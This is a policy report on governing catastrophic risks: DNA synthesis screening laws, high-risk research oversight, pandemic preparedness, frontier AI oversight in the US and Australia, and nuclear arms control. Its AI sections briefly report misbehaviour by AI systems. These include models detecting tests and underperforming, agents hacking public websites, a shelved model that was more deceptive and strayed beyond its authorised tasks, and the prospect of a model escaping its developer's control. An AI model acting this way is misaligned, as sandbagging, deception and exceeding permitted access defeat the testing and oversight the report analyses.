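Researchers worry most about delay and paperwork. The bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar tries to address this. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks, and suppliers could ask the government for help with ambiguous results. In a statement from Cotton's office, Klobuchar defended customer checks, saying companies should know who is buying genetic material and how they will use it. Two of the largest suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, endorsed the bill.

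That support also raises concern about regulatory capture, which Hopkins lists among the risks. Large companies might shape the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. Hovde and colleagues reply that a uniform standard makes this harder and that free screening tools are available. However, small suppliers would still have to pay staff to investigate suspicious orders.

The bill would also require the White House, within 90 days, to review who oversees biological research and plan improvements. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, consider this review one of the bill's main benefits, because no federal body is clearly accountable for biological risks.

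In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former officials and DNA suppliers in an open letter asking Congress for compulsory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), organised the letter with another think tank. Quartz (2026) reported that the letter's central concern was the speed of AI progress. AI executives have some interest in promoting a rule whose costs fall on another industry, so the support of the DNA suppliers, who would bear those costs, is more persuasive.

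A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. If the merged bill passed by spring 2027 and the Commerce Department then took its full year, binding rules would arrive in spring 2028.

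### Dangerous research and the proposed board

Screening does little about accidents in laboratories that already hold dangerous pathogens. Even the low end of the range RAND's assessment cited for such accidents is high enough to deserve attention.

Trump's 2025 order also called for an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The White House issued a policy to do this in July 2026. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy stops federal funding for such research in the United States and for some research abroad, and expands independent review of other risky studies. It generally allows purely computational research, including designing new biological agents, but applies once a proposal includes making an agent that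 meets the policy's definition. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, argued that some research is too risky to pursue.

Under the Risky Research Review Act (S. 854), federal agencies would have to submit proposals for high-risk research to an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board, which would decide whether they could fund each one and what safety controls to require. A Senate committee chaired by Rand Paul approved the bill in July 2025, and it has been on the Senate's calendar since that September, according to CongressDocket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025).

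Supporters want a separate board because an agency that wants a project to succeed is poorly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous. Many virologists object that this kind of oversight delays work on vaccines and on the diseases most likely to cause the next pandemic. They have some reason to worry, because the bill covers research on any organism or virus if someone could misapply the research to threaten the public, which might include much ordinary microbiology. A narrower definition would answer much of the objection without weakening control over the experiments that matter most.

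The board would be harder to ignore than the White House pandemic office, because agencies could not award the grants without it. When the pandemic office lost its staff, coordination stopped and few people noticed. But a board without members could hold up research across the country, so universities would press the president to fill the seats.

Both the July policy and the bill work through federal funding, so neither would stop a privately funded laboratory. The bill would be harder for a later president to reverse than the policy.

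### Australia's import permits

Australian law has no general requirement to screen DNA orders. According to a note released by the Department of Home Affairs, the Gene Technology Act 2000 regulates certain activities with genetically modified organisms, not specific materials, people or laboratories. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) suggests reviewing the rules on DNA synthesis and notes that New Zealand was already considering regulation. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* argues for regulation on the grounds that Canberra cannot police every AI model but can control the suppliers and machines that turn a digital design into physical DNA.

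On 4 May 2026 more than 125 experts and members of the public wrote to Julie Collins, the agriculture minister, with a proposal that would not need a new law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released their letter under freedom of information rules. Australians already need permits to import synthetic DNA, and the Director of Biosecurity can add conditions to those permits. The signatories asked the government to:

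- allow imports only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers when they find a sequence of concern
- prioritise background checks for people seeking higher-risk permits
- review the wider system, including domestic production and benchtop machines.

Collins could adopt the permit condition quickly, and much of the market already complies because major suppliers screen voluntarily. But permits don't cover DNA that someone makes inside Australia, and a person willing to break the law might not apply for one. The signatories also told Collins that screening would add no burden for the regulator, yet they asked for a way to verify that foreign suppliers comply, and someone would have to do the verifying. Australia could reduce that work by accepting the American list of approved suppliers once it exists.

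The signatories included the philosopher Toby Ord, the independent MP Kate Chaney, and the heads of Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia. When they asked the agriculture department to act, they relied on the government's National AI Plan of December 2025, which leaves each regulator to deal with AI-related harms in its own field. The government does not appear to have answered them publicly. Australia would not be acting alone, since the United Kingdom has issued screening guidance and the European Commission has proposed legislation.

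### What experts expected screening to achieve

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. They asked how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 59 per cent had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

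The median expert forecasts for 2028 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
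| The same, with mandatory screening and AI safeguards | 0.4 per cent |

On these figures, screening and AI safeguards together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. To achieve this, AI companies would have to prevent users from getting round their models' restrictions and keep the most capable models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them. All the major economies would also have to require screening. The published summary doesn't separate the effect of screening from that of the AI safeguards, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to a DNA screening law.

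Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the present risk is therefore closer to 1.5 per cent than to 0.3 per cent. They might now give a lower figure because no epidemic immediately followed, but a year or two without one is weak evidence about a risk of that size.

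These forecasts are rough, but they imply that cutting the yearly chance by 0.85 percentage points would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year worldwide, because the epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people. About 34 of those deaths would be American. At $14.2 million per death, averting them would be worth about $480 million a year to the United States alone, nearly a hundred times what H.R. 3029 would authorise for NIST. The AI safeguards and the suppliers' own checks would cost far more than NIST's share, but the benefit would easily cover them.

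Specialists consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also favoured combining AI safeguards with screening. They admitted that it is hard to measure how much AI improves people's ability to do laboratory biology, but thought governments could reduce the risk without settling that question.

### Catching an outbreak early

According to 王, Gronvall sees screening as only one of many tools and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These measures work against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

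Early warning gives all the other measures more time to work. The Belfer Center considers outbreak detection too reactive, because health systems often identify a threat after it has begun to spread. Testing sewage can be faster. In 2022, British laboratories repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had seen any cases of paralysis there, and health authorities offered booster doses to children aged one to nine.

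There is good evidence for monitoring a virus that scientists already know how to look for, but nobody may be testing for an engineered pathogen. To find one, laboratories would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar that is growing quickly. This is technically possible, but no country has shown that a national system could detect a new pathogen early enough to contain it. A trial at a few major airports and city sewage plants would be a sensible way to find out. The government would also need to decide in advance who acts on a warning, or the time gained by early detection would be wasted.

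### Masks and cleaner air

Protective equipment can help before anyone knows what the pathogen is. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, filters at least 95 per cent of the particles in a standard laboratory test. Masks work less well in daily life, mainly because people wear them loosely or only part of the time. In a randomised trial across about 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign that raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by about a tenth. Another trial, with about 1,000 health workers in several countries, was inconclusive about whether N95 respirators protected them better than surgical masks.

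Neither trial tested whether the equipment would keep essential workers at their jobs during a much deadlier outbreak, which is the purpose of a stockpile. Workers would then have strong reasons to wear it properly. The supply shortage is better documented. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in one year of a severe pandemic.

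Reusable respirators would be a better purchase for most workers because each can last for months of use and years in storage. Buying them for two million essential workers in Australia would cost A$100 million at an assumed price of A$50 each. That cost would be justified if the stockpile averted 17 expected deaths. Good Ancestors estimates that pandemics cause an average of 190 Australian deaths a year, so the respirators would need to prevent less than 1 per cent of the deaths expected over ten years.

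Cleaner indoor air protects people even if they don't wear masks. Buildings can bring in more fresh air, filter indoor air, or use ultraviolet lamps to kill germs near the ceiling. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a hospital in Lima, where researchers sent air from a ward to cages of guinea pigs. About 35 per cent of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected with tuberculosis, compared with under 10 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward.

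There is less evidence that cleaner air prevents disease in people. A small randomised trial of air purifiers in Australian aged-care homes found fewer respiratory infections in rooms that had them, but the difference could have been due to chance. People also catch infections outside the building under study, which makes any benefit hard to detect. Governments could start by cleaning the air in hospitals and aged-care homes, where ordinary infections do the most harm, and fund larger trials there before changing the building code for every office. The savings from even a modest reduction in winter flu might cover much of the equipment's cost.

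### Faster vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines have the strongest evidence of any of these containment measures. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, the first volunteer received a trial dose of Moderna's vaccine in March, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised vaccines in December. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented 14 to 20 million deaths worldwide in its first year.

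The G7 has backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Most of the delay in 2020 came after scientists had designed the vaccines, while companies ran trials and built up production. To save that time, governments would have to test vaccines against each major family of viruses in advance, agree on trial designs and keep factories ready. COVID-19 may also have been an unusually easy target, since scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, whereas they still have no effective vaccine against HIV after four decades.

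American policy has moved away from mRNA, the technology behind the fastest of those vaccines. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. In Australia, by contrast, Moderna has built an mRNA vaccine factory in Melbourne with government support. It can produce up to 100 million doses a year, more than three for every Australian. The factory would be especially valuable in a pandemic severe enough for other countries to stop exporting vaccines. It would still need raw materials from abroad, so Australia should stockpile those as well.

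## Overseeing advanced AI

A company that sells DNA can check each order against a list of known dangerous sequences, but no comparable list exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers learn what a new model can do mostly by testing it, and users sometimes find abilities that the tests missed. A government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has to decide how much to rely on what developers report and how much to find out for itself.

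### From promises to prohibitions

Governments have six main ways to oversee developers, listed here from the lightest to the strictest:

| Form of oversight | Example | What the regulator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Accord between the White House and six companies, 2026 | Whether the companies are keeping their promises |
| Disclosure duties | California's 2025 law on publishing safety plans | What to ask for, and when an answer is false or incomplete |
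| Outside audits | Registered evaluators, in a draft bill from the developer Anthropic | Which auditors are competent and independent |
| Government testing | Energy Department programme, in a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | How to find dangerous abilities in a model |
| Licensing | Nuclear power stations; neither country licenses AI models | What makes a model safe enough, before anyone uses it |
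| Power to block a release | Proposal under negotiation by Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | That a particular model is too dangerous, with evidence that would persuade a court |

Voluntary commitments require little government expertise, but they work only if the company recognises the danger and is willing to make sacrifices to avoid it. Licensing requires the most expertise. Nuclear regulators can judge a reactor design before anyone builds it because engineers understand how reactors fail. Nobody understands AI models that well, so a licensing body might end up approving applications because the paperwork is complete, or refusing almost all of them. A power to block releases is easier to use well because officials need to judge only the specific model awaiting release, but somebody has to test that model first.

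Tests of AI systems can also be unreliable. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) mentions experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and underperformed. A regulator who gets a reassuring result therefore has to work out whether the model is harmless or recognised the test.

Governments are also slow. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers release new frontier models many times a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*), so some of those models could be obsolete before anyone assesses them. The act's definition of a major system also excludes any with fewer than 500 Pentagon users, although only a handful of officials might be using the most powerful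 ones. The act also ordered a committee of senior officials to prepare for much more advanced AI, but gave it no staff or budget of its own.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had signed. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. All the commitments are voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

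The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

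The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Hawley and Blumenthal cited recent incidents of this kind, in which AI agents hacked into public websites, when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

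The companies have promised to hire auditors by a certain date, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit or publishing the findings. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The accord is still better than nothing. Journalists can check in January whether each company has named an auditor, and directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to plead ignorance if something goes wrong. But a company can drop its promises if it finds them too expensive, and the next president can abandon the accord. President Biden's 2023 executive order went further and required developers to report safety tests on their largest models to the government, but President Trump revoked it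 on his first day back in office.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a law instead, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would apply to any AI system that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers would have to hand over whatever the programme requested, including computer code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

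A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban matters more, because the minimum fine alone might not deter a company the size of OpenAI, which spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, or about $52 million a day.

The bill would not require a model to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even after government testers had found it dangerous. The programme would mainly produce information. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring the hardware that runs AI. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

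This order is sensible because Congress would learn what tests can show before deciding whether to license anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, published a favourable analysis of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), but objected that developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it inside the company. A model could escape its developer's control before any release. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a large training run, so the Secretary might be able to ask for information early, but Congress should make that power explicit. MIRI also wanted the permanent plan to address development in other countries.

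Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money. It also calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers would face penalties for withholding information, and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. That is probably right, and the sponsors are fairly open about it. The lack of money is the more serious problem, since the Energy Department would need specialists whom AI companies can pay far more.

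*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. The bill may also advance as part of a much larger draft from Senator Blackburn's office, which has a part on AI risk whose section headings match the bill's main provisions.

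### The Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune proposal

Three senators with more control over the Senate's agenda have been negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They had published no text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported the terms that Senate aides had described to Reuters.

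US senators were negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most advanced AI models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were debating how companies would show that they had taken reasonable precautions, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

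Cruz described the work as covering catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. Unless the final text is broader, that would leave out cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. But one advantage of the narrow scope is that government testers can find nuclear dangers that a company's own staff might not recognise. Government scientists know more than AI companies about what would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and much of that knowledge is classified.

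The senators disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar has insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) considered the bill the most likely way to pass AI safety legislation this year, but by the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the short session after the November election. The senators will probably have to start again in the next Congress.

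### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A federal judge, rather than an agency, would decide whether to stop the model (BagheeraAltered, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, 2026).

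*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. Hashim compared the bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that a safety group criticised an early draft of the FRONTIER Act in June for doing too little.

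Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few offices that had asked for it, and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, because a first draft tends to anchor negotiations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic did promise to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

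The word "imminent" is the draft's biggest weakness, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose one frontier model in a hundred is truly dangerous. A good test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it would flag about 0.9 dangerous ones and 5 safe ones, so a flagged model would have about a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous:

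0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.95) = 0.15

A judge would be unlikely to call a 15 per cent chance of mass casualties an imminent catastrophe. Yet it is ample reason to hold a model back for a month of further tests, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Congress could give officials a short, renewable power to delay a release on reasonable suspicion, and reserve the judge's higher standard for a permanent ban.

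The evaluators also have a conflict of interest. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next time. Esther Duflo and other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who checked their pollution. The economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing AI is much harder than measuring pollution, but Commerce, or the White House under its accord, could assign evaluators in the same way.

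Evaluators would also have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent risk. An evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it, so the 72 hours should start when the risk is discovered.

### State laws and the fight over federal override

Two states passed their own AI laws while Congress negotiated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same approach but gives developers 72 hours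 to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

Both are disclosure laws. Companies must tell the public what they have promised and can be penalized for lying, but the laws don't let a state stop a release or set a safety standard.

Companies complain that they could face 50 different sets of rules. The difference between a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline is a small example, and a developer can handle it by always meeting the shorter one. But the complaint would become serious if states began to require different tests or design changes. National security is also a federal responsibility, and few states could hire people able to judge whether a model helps with weapons.

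Opponents of overriding state AI laws reply that states have acted while Congress has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would override state laws for three years, and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

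As a compromise, Congress could override a state duty only once a federal duty at least as strict is in force. If the federal law also had an expiry date, state laws would revive unless Congress renewed it, giving companies a reason to support renewal. Overriding state laws first and promising federal standards later would leave the public with less information than it has now.

### Australia's change of course

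In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including requirements for risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Most concerned everyday uses such as hiring and medicine. The proposal mattered for catastrophic risk because it would also have covered advanced general-purpose models, and one of its legal options was a new AI Act.

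Ed Husic, the minister responsible, left the ministry after the May 2025 election. That August, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had reviewed the gaps in existing law. The December 2025 National AI Plan dropped the guardrails and relies on existing laws and regulators, helped by a new AI Safety Institute.

The assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton, gave the fullest public account of the institute's priorities in July 2026, according to Weatherall. He warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". The institute is to test new models, help regulators respond to new risks, and promote Australia's interests in AI development and international rules. It is already working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study what happens when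 many AI agents interact. It is also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on their users' goals and values.

The institute's head, Kate Conroy, also plans to work on immediate harms to Australians, especially the most vulnerable. That is reasonable for a public body, but it spreads a small budget over more work. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it can test unreleased models only if foreign companies agree.

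Before the 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety called for an institute and an AI Act, but they have won only the institute. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper* calls for an Act with flexible definitions of high-risk systems, a stronger safety standard for advanced models, and a global treaty that could cap what AI systems can do. It cites polling in which 86 per cent of Australians supported a new regulatory body. This shows that the idea is popular, but it doesn't measure what people would give up for a regulator. Australians have not yet had to choose between having one and getting early access to a new model.

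### What a country with few developers can achieve

Australia cannot supervise the training of a model in California, but it can test models once they are available, control how its hospitals and agencies use them, and set conditions for companies that sell to Australians. Its data centres also give it some influence, since the government already regulates critical infrastructure.

Australia's best bargaining position is to ask companies for little extra work. An Australian Act could require any company selling a frontier model in the country to give the institute the safety plans and incident reports it already prepares for California, along with any test results it shares with the American or British governments. Companies are unlikely to leave a market of 28 million people to avoid sharing documents they already have. Some might well delay their products there if Australia demanded model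 weights or required a separate approval.

The institute could also concentrate on one kind of AI testing, following Andrew Leigh's advice that Australia should specialise. This suits AI testing because a test for dangerous interactions between agents is as useful in the United States or Britain as in Australia. A small institute that develops such a test can get it used by companies that it could never regulate.

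Its budget will limit how much it can do. The per-resident figures below use rounded populations, and the rest come from Weatherall.

| Institute | Budget | Per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.4 million over four years | A$7.4 million | 26 cents |
| Canada | About A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 24 cents |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | A$11 million | A$1.80 |

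Australia spends about as much per person as Canada but less in total, and the total matters more because a test costs the same to develop in a small country as in a large one. If each employee costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, the Australian institute's budget would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing. Britain's AI Security Institute received around A$460 million in the 2025 spending review. The Australian institute's annual spending equals little more than two hours of OpenAI's 2025 research budget.

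Australia values a statistical life at A$5.9 million, so the institute justifies its yearly budget if it averts 1.25 expected Australian deaths a year. To do so, it would need to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed five in nine people, the size Shulman and Thornley considered, by about 1 in 12 million. Matching Singapore's budget would cost another A$3.7 million a year, less than the value of one statistical life. Nobody can prove that the institute has even that much effect on events overseas, but the required effect is small enough that the government should spend more and see what the extra money produces.

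### Whether oversight has changed anything

In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a rare outside check of a company's safety case. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

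The review is good evidence that outside reviewers can add to what the public evidence shows. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a disclosure law alone would not have revealed this. The review also shows that a reassuring audit can quickly become outdated, because if the models are safe only because their capabilities are limited, the conclusion needs to be checked again for each more capable model. Anthropic agreed to METR's review, but a company with more to hide might refuse, which is the main argument for making audits compulsory.

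Company safety rules sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release that October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI lost sales and publicity by waiting, so its standards did constrain it to some degree.

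Regulators should be careful about generalising from this case. OpenAI designed the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result, and outsiders are more likely to hear about models a company holds back than about those it releases despite doubts. OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November, so it gave up a product for only weeks. Nobody knows whether it would have done the same if a rival had been about to overtake it.

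A delay by one company does little to postpone dangerous AI capabilities. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. If that ratio held, a one-year pause by the same company would postpone them by about three weeks. The effect is small partly because other developers carry on and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues.

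The estimate comes from a model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The direction of the estimated effect is much more believable. A delay by one company is worthwhile because of the security work done in the meantime, but only a rule that binds every leading developer could postpone the danger by much. American law could bind most of them but not those in China, which is why MIRI and the Australian white paper both call for international agreements.

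### Does regulation slow useful work or protect large firms?

Opponents of regulation argue that it would delay benefits as well as dangers. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Delay does harm. If a better model would speed up the search for a cancer drug, people die while officials test it. But the harm has to be very large to outweigh even a small reduction in catastrophic risk. Suppose that reviews before release cost the United States 0.1 per cent of its GDP each year, or about $30 billion, which is probably far too high for a process that affects a handful of companies. If each life saved is valued at $14.2 million, the reviews would break even by averting about 2,100 expected American deaths a year. A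 1-in-90,000 reduction in the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill five in nine Americans would achieve this.

This calculation helps only if the reviews work. An office without enough skilled staff could impose the full burden of review without catching any problems, and companies would be right to resent it. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a deadline, such as 30 days, after which a company may release its model unless officials have given written reasons for holding it.

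The other common objection, also raised against DNA screening rules, is that regulation favours large firms. Anthropic's leaked bill is a fair example of how early such firms get involved in drafting. House members Russell Fry and Suhas Subramanyam founded a caucus in September 2026, partly to bring small AI businesses into the debate.

Thresholds spare most small companies the heaviest requirements. Almost no start-up could reach a threshold of 10^26 calculations, because training a model at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. However, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, so a ten-person company that adapted a large, freely downloadable model could face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day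 as Google. Congress could exempt small firms that adapt a model already submitted for testing by its original developer, unless they remove the model's safeguards.

Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date, because better training methods will let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer calculations. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a congressional resolution approving it became law. Congress could let the Secretary lower the threshold for up to a year while it decides.

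## Reducing the chance of nuclear war

Governments have more experience trying to control nuclear weapons than trying to control AI. For decades the United States and Russia relied on treaties that limited their arsenals. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Other measures, such as crisis hotlines and reviews of command systems, require less trust between rivals.

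### How a war could start

A government might decide to use nuclear weapons even with accurate information, perhaps because it was losing a conventional war. Better hotlines and regular talks between rivals could help leaders stop a crisis from escalating that far.

A false warning could start a nuclear war if leaders believed that missiles were coming and fired back. The main proposal for reducing this risk is a failsafe review, in which a government checks its warning and command systems for faults, likely human errors and openings for hackers. Many specialists also want a firm rule that humans control launch decisions, so that an AI system can never act on a false alarm by itself.

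Someone might also launch a nuclear weapon without authority. Failsafe reviews would test the locks, codes and two-person rules that guard against this. These safeguards would not stop a reckless order from a US president, who can legally order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Some legislators want to limit that power.

Arms races raise the danger of nuclear war indirectly. A government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire early, and larger arsenals would make any war more destructive. Treaties can cap the number of weapons, and inspections let each side check that the other is complying.

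### What inspections delivered

Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each country's inspectors checked the other's work. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 because Russia had built a missile that the treaty banned.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which satellites cannot do.

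The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and had not resumed them when the treaty expired almost six years later. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, though it promised to keep to the limits. Inspections seem to work well while relations are tolerable but to stop when relations worsen, which is when they are most needed.

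The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* (2025) proposes verifying future nuclear arms limits by remote sensing, with the two sides cooperating to make it easier. This would provide less detail than on-site inspections, but a government could not end it during a dispute by refusing visas to inspectors.

### American policy since the treaty expired

Four months before New START expired, President Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, and called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

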